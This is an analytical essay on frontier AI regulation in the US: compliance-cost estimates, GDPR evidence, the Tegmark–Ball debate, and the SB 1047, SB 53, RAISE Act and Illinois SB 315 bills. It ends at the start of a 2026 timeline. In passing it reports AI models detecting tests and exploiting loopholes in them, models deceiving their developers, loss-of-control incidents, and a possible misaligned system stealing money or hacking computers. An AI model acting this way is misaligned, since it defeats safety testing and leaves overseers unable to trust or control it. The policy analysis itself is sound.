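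The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between acting early and waiting as an "evidence dilemma", because AI abilities improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. More than 100 experts helped to prepare the report, which does not recommend a policy.

Bengio and colleagues write that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could be missed before release. This weakens the case for pre-approval, because officials would be relying on tests that a model might recognise, and the case for waiting, because the tests may become less informative as models improve. Governments would have to rely more on what models do in real use, including inside the companies that build them, and outsiders will see little of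 that unless companies have to report it.

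## What would intervention cost?

People who say intervention would sacrifice too much usually have one of four harms in mind. A rule can delay medicines, discoveries and economic growth. It can force companies to spend money on lawyers and paperwork. It can weaken competition by keeping new companies out. It can also concentrate power over AI in the state or in a few licensed companies.

The size of each cost depends on the rule's rung on the ladder. The table entries below are judgements, and a badly drafted law could be worse than its row suggests.

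| Rung | Delayed benefits | Compliance spending | Weaker competition | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency law | Almost none | Low | Little | Little |
| Liability | Some, if companies hold back risky products | Insurance and legal fees | Favours companies that can survive a lawsuit | Little |
| Mandatory audit | Weeks, if a release has to wait for the auditor | Moderate | Some | Some, in the hands of auditors |
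| Pre-approval | Months, or longer if officials refuse | High | High, because newcomers wait without revenue | High, in officials and licensed companies |
| Slowdown | The length of the wait | Low | Uncertain, since rivals may catch up | Some, in whoever sets the pace |
| Ban | Everything that needs the forbidden systems | Low for companies, high for enforcers | Ends competition above the limit | High, in whoever may still do the research |

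### What would a six-month delay forgo?

Max Tegmark said in his debate with Dean Ball, published by Shapira, that self-driving cars could soon save more than a million lives a year. Suppose he is right, and the number of lives saved each year rises steadily to a million over ten years, but a rule delays the start by six months. The number of lives lost to the delay depends on what happens to the rest of the rollout.

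| Effect of the rule | Extra deaths |
|---|---|
| The rollout is unaffected | 0 |
| It starts six months late but is back on schedule after two years | 50,000 |
| It starts six months late and stays six months behind | 500,000 |
| It never happens | 5 million in the first ten years |

The second row is plausible if something else, such as the supply of cars, would have held up the rollout anyway. The third is more likely if each stage depends on experience from the one before. The last might happen if investors gave up. In the middle two rows the technology is only postponed, but its later arrival doesn't help the people who die in the meantime.

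Half a million people are about 0.006% of the world's population. If only deaths count, the delay in the third row is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.006 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, the delay has to remove only about 0.6% of it. At Ball's estimate of 0.01%, it has to remove about 60%. A rule that also delayed new medicines would have to reduce the risk by proportionately more. The growth models described earlier allow for much larger benefits than safer roads, and delaying those would raise the required reduction further.

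Tegmark doubts that his proposals would delay self-driving cars at all. He distinguishes controllable tools, such as cars and the protein-modelling system AlphaFold, from superintelligence, and wants companies to develop the tools at full speed. If it took 20 years to build superintelligence safely, he would rather wait and use the tools in the meantime.

Ball doubts that a law could separate the two. He imagines a future model, GPT-7, that makes a century of scientific progress in five or ten years and is better at legal reasoning than any person. Many legal definitions of superintelligence would cover it, although he does not think it would be inherently dangerous. Tegmark is probably right about narrow tools, which do not need the most capable general models. But some of the largest benefits people hope for, especially in science, might come from a system like GPT-7, and a ban could prevent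 them.

### How much would compliance cost?

The most useful official cost estimate for a frontier transparency law comes from a rule the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. The rule would have required developers to report every quarter on their training plans, security measures and the results of tests for dangerous abilities, including self-replication (Federal Register, 2024).

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. At $100 an hour, the whole industry would spend about $500,000 a year. Industry groups objected that the estimate was much too low. One executive, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company rather than an AI laboratory, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company. Even the higher figure comes to about $12 million a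 year for all 15 companies, while training a single frontier model can cost hundreds of millions.

Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer. Their guesses for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours per company. This is weak evidence, but even the highest guess would not make the rule expensive for a frontier developer.

The extra cost of the state laws is probably small too, because they mostly require what leading developers already do. In a California State Senate press release, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the state's transparency law, SB 53, described it as turning companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that state proposals resembling industry practice had become law while the most demanding ones had failed. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it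 close to California's. The similarity reduces duplicated work. Taxpayers also bear some of the cost. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 estimated that the state's Department of Justice would need funding likely in the low millions of dollars a year.

Costs rise quickly when a rule covers more companies. Economists working for California estimated that new privacy rules on risk assessments and automated decisions would cost about $1 billion in their first year. The rules could cover as many as 52,326 businesses. Rinehart thinks the true cost is higher, because the economists averaged in scenarios where only a quarter or half of those businesses had to comply.

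The European Union's AI Act also covers many companies. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put total compliance costs at €100 million to €500 million by 2025. This was up to 4 or 5% of investment in high-risk AI, a category that includes software for grading students. Checking that systems complied could add another 2 to 5%.

News reports soon carried a much larger estimate from the Center for Data Innovation, that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. The Center had apparently applied a compliance cost of 17% to all spending on AI. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by the researchers who had produced the 17% figure, disputed the estimate. They had assumed that only about 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, which by itself reduces €30 billion to about €3 billion. The 17% also applied only to companies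 that were not already doing any of the required work.

CEPS was defending its own study, but it was right about the error. The 10% assumption is less secure. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the Act defined high-risk systems too broadly for the share to be that low, and asked for a new assessment in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022). The EU's own reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, also gave one version of the assessment a negative opinion, which is recorded in *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*.

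All these figures are forecasts, and such forecasts have a poor record, including those for environmental rules. In 2018, US government auditors reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork and found large errors in both directions. The EU figures also predate the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so they are of little use for estimating what a frontier developer pays.

### Did Europe's privacy law weaken competition?

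Compliance spending can weaken competition if every company pays about the same amount, whatever its size. CEPS estimated that a company without a quality management system would have to spend between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up under the AI Act. At the higher figure, a company with 50 products pays €6,600 per product, while a start-up with one product pays the full €330,000.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to protect personal data and often to get consent before using it. Violations can bring fines of up to 4% of annual revenue.

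Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47.2%. The apps that disappeared had accounted for only 3.3% of usage on average. The fall in new apps mattered more, because developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed, so fewer new apps means fewer successful ones. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. In the researchers' model, the value that users get from apps eventually falls by 32%.

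The study has no unaffected group for comparison, because the law applies to any developer with European users. About 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared in the year after the law took effect, but the figures for six distant countries, including Japan and India, ranged from 38% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues interpret these similar rates as a sign that the law affected the whole world, but they would also be similar if something else had removed the apps.

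Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argue that Google was responsible for the drop in apps. The company had begun to remove outdated apps and copies of popular ones, and more than a month before the law took effect, over 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, saw no comparable drop.

This is a strong objection to the finding about apps that disappeared. It is a weaker objection to the finding about new apps, because Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps fell by about half in Apple's store too. That fall began before the law took effect, perhaps because developers saw the law coming or because the market was already full. The law probably reduced the number of new apps, but other causes could account for part of the 47.2% fall.

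The evidence on investment has a better comparison group. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. The decline was larger in the first six months than in the next six.

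Some of that money may have gone to American companies instead, which would widen the gap between the two regions without reducing worldwide investment by the same amount. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), a later study, fits this explanation. It compared industries that depend heavily on data with those that do not, in both Europe and the United States. In Europe's data-dependent industries, funding rounds with American investors and no EU participants fell by 19.2% relative to the rest.

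*Privacy & Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2019) also found that websites used fewer outside technology vendors after the law, and that the market for those vendors became more concentrated, with large suppliers gaining share. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviewed the wider literature and concluded that most studies had found harm to companies. It also found some improvements in privacy, which the estimates of lost apps and deals leave out.

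### Do those results apply to frontier AI?

The privacy law applies to anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, including a student who makes apps at weekends and who may drop an app rather than pay for legal advice. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers. Because of the law, one in seven had withdrawn an app and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. A frontier transparency law would not cover these developers. If it used the spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss, it would apply to five to ten American companies, all of which can afford lawyers.

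The privacy law also reduced some companies' revenue, because it limited what they could do with data. In the same survey, 38% of developers who depended on advertising reported lower income. A law that only requires disclosure does not restrict what a company can sell, so the falls in new apps and venture deals are poor guides to the cost of a transparency law.

They are more relevant to pre-approval. Jia suggested that uncertainty about how to comply had discouraged investors in Europe. People who invest in a young AI company hope it will grow large enough to need a licence, so doubts about getting one could put them off years in advance. Waiting for approval could also be expensive. A challenger that spends $50 million a month on staff and computing would spend $300 million during a six-month review, while an established company could keep selling its older models.

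That gives established companies a reason to support licensing. ICLE's *AI Regulation Needs a Light Touch* argues that companies can profit from rules that raise their rivals' costs, and suggests that this helps explain why Sam Altman once asked the Senate for a central AI regulator. Smaller companies may also suffer if a developer has to withdraw a model they have built products on, as happened for weeks with Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

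### Who would end up with the power?

Ball told Shapira that his nightmare is tyranny, which worries him more than losing an AI race to China. He imagines a small group with little democratic legitimacy controlling a tool of violence, a class below it living off legal privileges, and below them a large underclass with almost no power over their own lives. He thinks licensing would make this outcome substantially more likely.

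A ban could have a similar effect. Ball argues that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a government that banned it would still have to let some group continue the research. That group would have a monopoly, perhaps as part of a worldwide government cartel.

Companies could also become too powerful without any help from the state. Ball told 80,000 Hours that an OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us", and compared this to South Korea, where he said about 30 families own companies that account for about 60% of the economy. He sees open-weight models as a possible defence. If many people can build and run capable AI, they depend less on a few suppliers, who then find it harder to raise prices or dictate terms.

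Open weights would not be enough. Someone still has to pay for training and give the model away, and running thousands of copies requires data centres that few people own. An American licensing law could weaken the defence further. A developer cannot promise to monitor or recall a model that strangers have downloaded, so officials might refuse to license open-weight models. People who wanted one would then have to rely on foreign developers, many of them Chinese.

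The same lack of control is the strongest argument against open weights. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can help everyone who downloads it. Tegmark points out that nobody wants supermarkets to sell hydrogen bombs, even though this would spread power more widely. Open-weight models protect people from a monopoly only if they are useful enough to compete with it, and such models are also more likely to be dangerous.

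Ball proposes controlling the physical steps that a dangerous plan requires. An attacker who designs a virus with AI still has to obtain its genetic material, so governments can require DNA manufacturers to screen orders. Such rules, which Ball worked on in the White House, would reduce the danger from open-weight models without restricting the models. This is a good answer for biological weapons but a weaker one for loss of control, because a misaligned system could steal money or break into computers without ordering anything from a laboratory.

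### What would doing nothing cost?

Power can also become concentrated if governments do not act. Tegmark told Shapira that some critics of superintelligence, including Bernie Sanders on the left and Steve Bannon on the right, fear that it would make workers obsolete and leave them dependent on handouts. Critics on Sanders's side also see a tiny group in San Francisco gaining more power than anyone in history. Someone who opposes licensing because it concentrates power therefore has to compare that concentration with the power the leading companies might gain without licensing.

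Governments could also lose some of AI's benefits by doing too little. The European Commission argued that people and businesses adopt AI more slowly when they do not trust it. In the self-driving car example, if a series of accidents made people wary and the rollout took eleven years instead of ten, 500,000 more people would die. A rule that delayed the whole rollout by six months would lead to the same number of deaths. However, the Commission's summary includes no estimate of how much regulation increases trust, so supporters cannot assume that a rule would prevent the slower rollout.

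Accidents can also lead to harsher rules. The drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and Congress responded in 1962 by making American drug regulation much stricter. Tegmark wrongly told Ball that the victims included more than 100,000 American babies. There were very few American victims because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had never approved the drug.

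Even a suspected accident can lead to restrictions. As Tegmark noted, the US government has restricted experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although scientists still disagree about whether such research caused the Covid-19 pandemic. Similarly, a careful AI company could face severe rules because of a careless competitor.

Even someone who cares only about rapid progress might therefore want some regulation. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an accident that would lead to a three-year ban, and a light rule would halve that chance. The rule would prevent 0.15 years of expected delay, or about eight weeks, so it would speed up AI on average if it caused less delay than that. But thalidomide and Covid are only two examples, and neither shows how often accidents lead to excessive rules. The argument also works only if the rule does prevent accidents.

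### Who should have to prove what?

Tegmark wants AI companies to show independent experts that a powerful model is safe enough before they release it, as drug companies must do with new drugs. He thinks a law could require this without defining superintelligence. It could list unacceptable harms, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and leave each company to show that its model was unlikely to cause them. He gave the example of nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years before it may start building a reactor.

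Ball replied that regulators rarely ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation officials check, for example, that the metal in a plane's engines meets a technical standard, but they do not make the manufacturer prove that the plane will never crash. Nobody has a comparable list of checks for a general-purpose AI model.

Without such a list, the interest groups that Ball fears could raise other issues, such as jobs. He would oppose a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote in public on whether each new frontier model was likely to take over the world, but he would not worry much about the results. A panel of unions and other groups that could also consider employment might block a model that was good for society.

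Ball thinks supporters of any top-down regulation should themselves have to meet a high burden of proof. He argues that the FDA judges drugs by their average results in large groups because it assumes a disease is much the same in everyone. Scientists now know that one person's cancer can differ greatly from another's, but an industry has grown up around the old trials and is hard to change. He wants deep reform of the FDA and fears that an AI agency would be built on mistaken assumptions of its own.

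Tegmark agrees that people should regulate most technologies after learning from their mistakes, as governments did when they required seat belts after drivers had died. He thinks this stops working once a technology is so powerful that a single mistake is too many. Ball accepts that lawsuits are not enough for such a mistake, because a pandemic could do $100 trillion of damage and no AI company could pay for it. When Tegmark asked whether safety standards for general models might arrive only after superintelligence, Ball answered, "Maybe. Yes." Waiting that long is acceptable only if superintelligence is very unlikely to take over, as Ball believes.

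Tegmark's proposal has a different weakness. Nobody can yet estimate the risk from superintelligence the way engineers estimate the risk of a meltdown, by testing pumps and valves and studying how they fail. Tegmark and three students estimated that one popular method of controlling superintelligence would fail 92% of the time, even in their most optimistic scenario. A company that relied on that method could not get approval. For the most capable systems, pre-approval would therefore amount to a ban until research improved, with most of a ban's drawbacks. Tegmark would welcome the ban, but a legislator who had voted for something like ordinary drug regulation might not expect it.

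Tegmark's and Ball's practical proposals were closer than the debate's title suggested. Tegmark said he would be happy to start by requiring only that companies make a good quantitative case that a model will not overthrow the US government. Ball said he might support asking companies for guarantees based on tests of their models, depending on the details. They still disagree about what should happen when the tests are inconclusive, as they often are today. Tegmark would keep the model in the laboratory, while Ball would generally let the company release it unless the company was being reckless or grossly negligent.

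## Which state laws have its holders opposed or accepted?

In 2024 California's governor vetoed a frontier AI safety bill, and over the next two years California, New York and Illinois each passed a lighter one. Many of the same people and groups took a public position on more than one of these bills. We can use their positions to distinguish people who object to particular rules, and should accept a bill once legislators remove them, from people who refuse all regulation and will keep finding new objections.

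### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first version, which Dean Ball analyzed in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, required developers to decide before training a large model whether they could rule out a "hazardous capability". This meant the ability to make certain disasters much easier to cause, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered a model's ability to do $500 million of damage by committing crimes on its own.

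Developers that could rule all this out would have had to certify it under penalty of perjury. The others would have had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and abandon the training if an unreasonable risk remained. A new state office would have overseen the system and charged developers fees to pay for it.

Opponents attacked the bill on all three layers. On size, Ball's email, published as Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), called models escaping from data centres "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". On tractability, he argued that nobody can guarantee how people will use a general-purpose tool. He showed that GPT-4 would write an email from the IT director of a wastewater plant telling staff to reset their passwords, and a hacker could use that email to break in. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation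 out of CA*, from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, added that companies would have to certify a model's safety before they had anything to test.

Objections to the bill's likely harms were mostly about innovation and open models. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that everyone is better off if anyone can do basic AI research and share the results. According to the newsletter From the New World, whose author campaigned against the bill, the start-up investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz each sent an open letter with hundreds of start-ups.

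Ball's email example is weaker than it looks, because the bill covered only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without the model, and hackers wrote convincing emails long before GPT-4. He also wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony, but that felony was perjury, which normally requires a deliberate lie. The objection to certifying a model before training was much stronger, and Wiener gave way on it. According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, by August 2024 the bill only required a developer to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in American negligence law, and write a safety plan.

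| Objection | Layer | The final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue models are science fiction | Size | Still covered them |
| Nobody can certify a model before training it | Tractability | Required reasonable care instead |
| Small models can be dangerous too | Tractability | Still exempted them |
| Liability is premature | Tractability | Kept it |
| Start-ups would be caught as training got cheaper | Cost | Applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train |

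Legislators also replaced the proposed state office with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 anyway on 29 September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve. He vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it selected models by their cost and the computation used to train them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

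Wiener replied, in a statement released by the California State Senate, that Newsom's message had criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. A bill can do both, so this alone does not make Newsom inconsistent. But extending the bill to small models would have covered the small developers that other opponents were trying to protect.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend an alternative. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, was one of its leaders. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the group's June 2025 report.

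SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report on each new model, but it doesn't set a standard for how safe a model has to be. Developers must tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It leaves out SB 1047's liability provisions and its board.

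Legislators weakened the bill further to satisfy its opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the annual revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also limited the reporting of several kinds of incident to cases that cause actual harm.

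That last change may have removed some of the information that makes a disclosure law useful. A developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, though an incident without injuries also counts if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic found no concealment in the four Claude break-ins of 2026, and there is no sign that anyone was hurt, so they probably did not count. Anthropic published its account anyway, but another company might not have.

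Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. In a statement published by the Governor of California (2025), Li and the two other leaders of the expert group said the law moved towards the "trust but verify" principles in their report. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, called the law a better first step than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047. It warned that quarterly risk summaries could become routine paperwork, and that legislators might respond with heavier rules.

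SB 53 selects models by training computation, which had been Newsom's main complaint a year earlier. He may have changed his mind, or the threshold may never have been decisive. It is also quite plausible, and the most charitable explanation, that he accepted a crude threshold because the new rules were lighter. The law also requires a state department to recommend updates to the definition every year, which partly meets his demand for adaptability.

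The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group remained opposed to SB 53, although the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. The California Chamber of Commerce said it would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. Lima-Strong reports in *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* that Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said the law risked squeezing out start-ups by regulating how companies develop AI. His claim is hard to reconcile with the text of the law. A company with less than $500 million in revenue has to publish only basic facts about its frontier models and report serious incidents, and most start-ups train no frontier models.

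### Why Ball changed his mind

Ball started writing against SB 1047 the day after its text appeared. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been "quite starkly opposed" to the first version, but that his opposition softened to moderate as Wiener amended the bill. By the end he thought supporters had a plausible case. He still thought the liability provisions were premature, disliked the compute threshold, and was less confident than the supporters about exactly what the catastrophic risks were.

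About a month after the last amendments, OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1. After using it briefly, Ball concluded that superhuman coding, or at least superhuman mathematical reasoning, was not far off. He later decided he had been slightly too optimistic about reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train o1, but he did not return to his old view. He and people in the AI safety world, including some behind SB 1047, had also come to understand each other better.

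SB 53, the later bill, left out the liability provisions, and he supported it. It still had the compute threshold "despite my best efforts", he said, and he expected everyone to regret that. He had named his objections in advance, changed his position when most of them no longer applied, and accepted a bill that he still thought had a serious flaw, as someone with reasoned objections to particular rules should.

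The case is limited as evidence because the bill and Ball's expectations changed at about the same time, so nobody can tell whether he would have supported SB 53 before o1, or SB 1047 after it. He had come to expect powerful abilities to arrive sooner, which matters for hacking and biological weapons as well as for loss of control. But he did not come to think that an AI takeover was likely, and he gave his estimate of 0.01% after he had backed SB 53.

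Ball also still thought that the federal government should write the rules. In 2024 he had helped draft a federal bill to block state laws like SB 1047, and a co-author announced the bill in From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal*. Three days after Newsom signed SB 53, Ball published a new proposal for overriding state AI laws, Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*.

### New York and Illinois

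New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Ha (2025) reports in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that the technology industry lobbied against the bill and that Hochul proposed to scale it back. She signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the final version in March 2026.

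Hochul's stated objection was that the bill placed broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments addressed this by copying much of California's law. They also cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Vagueness does not explain that nine-tenths cut, since legislators can clarify a duty without reducing the penalty for breaking it. An earlier amendment had removed a requirement for outside audits.

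Illinois brought audits back with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must have expertise in frontier safety and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result.

Three trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, argued that the audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare. It also points out that the auditor checks only whether a company has followed its own published plan. That is much easier than judging whether a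 model is safe.

This is a good answer to the trade groups, but under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a company can be fined for breaking its own plan, so a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise less. NYU Stern notes that some existing plans contain phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which are too vague for any auditor to find a violation. The fines also give companies only a weak reason to comply. For the smallest company that the heavier duties cover, with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue.

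Anthropic was the first AI developer to support Illinois's SB 315, according to its statement in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. OpenAI also endorsed it. The Trump administration, which opposes state laws on AI developers in general, opposed this one too, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

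The Chamber of Progress has opposed SB 1047, SB 53 and SB 315. Its objection to certifying untested models did not apply to SB 53, nor did its objection to audits apply to that bill's final text. This looks more like general opposition to state regulation than separate judgements of each bill. A group that wants a single national law could oppose every state bill without contradicting itself, but it should be able to name a national law it would accept.

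### The push for preemption

Preemption means that federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years. An article in Lawfare pointed out that the ban would have applied even if Congress set no rules of its own. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

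The vote count is an imperfect measure of opposition to preemption, because a senator could have voted against the ban and still wanted a national standard. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank that opposed the ban, says it failed because of serious drafting flaws and procedural problems. The ban's supporters had to fit it into the special rules for budget bills, and its vague wording reached further than they had publicly claimed. Later that year, supporters of preemption tried to attach it to another bill that Congress had to pass, according to the legal research group LawAI.

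President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he issued an executive order that authorised federal lawsuits against states over AI laws the administration considered harmful. The order also gave the Federal Trade Commission a role in challenging them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. It did not repeal any state law, and the privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the order, and Illinois acted seven months later.

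The main attempt in Congress in 2026, the draft Great American AI Act, would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the 2025 ban, it would replace them with federal safety rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that as written it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping. The three state laws were still in place at the end of 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the midterm elections to leave state laws varied while making a federal standard more likely.

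These proposals help to separate opponents who object to fifty sets of rules from those who want no rules for frontier developers at all. The first group should be content with one national set, even a fairly demanding one. The 2025 ban offered no national rules, so it suited the second group. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, who could accept a federal framework if it overrode state laws, is closer to the first group, as is Ball.

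### Do the states conflict?

The usual argument for preemption is that companies face a "patchwork" of state laws. The table compares the three laws aimed at catastrophic risk, so readers can check whether the argument holds for them. It draws mainly on *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
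|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits January 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Heavier duties | Revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Immediate danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
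| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A company can satisfy all three laws by following the strictest rule in each row. If it reports an incident to every state within 72 hours, it also meets California's deadline. Nothing in the table forces a company to do one thing in New York and the opposite in Illinois, as a serious patchwork would. Latham & Watkins expect existing compliance programmes to need only modest adjustments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the shared template a de facto national standard, but notes that companies must still deal with different agencies and extra duties in some states.

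All three laws also let a company comply by following a federal standard that the state has accepted as equivalent. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it requires audits at least as strict as the state's own.

The patchwork argument is stronger as a prediction. The Reason Foundation points to a Michigan bill that uses spending instead of computation to decide which companies it covers, applying to any that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model. If ten states chose their own definitions, a company might need lawyers just to find out which laws applied. New York's rules could also diverge from other states' because its financial regulator can write further rules and may ask for more information, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

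So far the states have moved closer together. MultiState (2025) predicted that aligning New York's bill with California's would help to defend both against the complaint that state laws form a patchwork, and Hochul's amendments did align them. That complaint is probably fairer for the many state laws on chatbots, hiring and other uses of AI, which vary more, but their variation is no reason to override the three laws on catastrophic risk.

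### What campaign money shows

Both sides have paid to influence these laws. Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the largest technology companies put millions of dollars into a late campaign against SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, launched advertisements in Massachusetts in June 2026. The advertisements urged Representative Lori Trahan, co-author of the Great American AI Act, to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to ArcaMax. Advocacy groups had also co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, which in California means they helped promote the bills and often helped write them.

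Money affects which arguments the public hears and how often, but it is weak evidence about whether those arguments are true. A company usually funds people who already agree with it, so a grant does not show that the recipient is insincere. Whether Illinois had no certified AI auditors, as the trade groups claimed, does not depend on who made the claim, and anyone can check it. Readers have more reason to discount claims that only the company can check, such as how much a law would cost it or whether it would cancel a product.

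A group's past positions are often a better guide than its donors to how much weight its view of a bill deserves. The Chamber of Progress has opposed very different state bills, so readers will learn little about the next one from its opposition. The Reason Foundation usually argues for less regulation, so its qualified approval of SB 53 is better evidence that the law's requirements are light. Ball took his job at OpenAI the year after he came to support SB 53, so the job cannot explain his support.

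Support from companies needs the same scrutiny. Anthropic and OpenAI will have to pay for the Illinois audits, so their endorsements suggest they consider the cost bearable. But both already have safety teams and published plans, and a rival that has just passed $500 million in revenue might find an audit harder. Their support could reflect sincere concern about risk, a wish to burden competitors, or both.

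When Pritzker signed SB 315, he said that many in Congress were "captive to special interests" that profit from having no regulation, according to the Daily Herald. Lobbying may well have helped delay a federal law, but it did not save the 2025 moratorium.

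## What happened when the US government stepped in during 2026?

In April 2026, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models. That month, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not release to the public. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Over the next three months, the Trump administration drafted a plan to review such models, shelved it and signed a weaker version. It then used its export powers in a way that took a model off the market.

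| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and gives it only to selected partners |
| 21 May | President Trump calls off the signing of an order with a review of up to 90 days |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order, with a voluntary review of up to 30 days |
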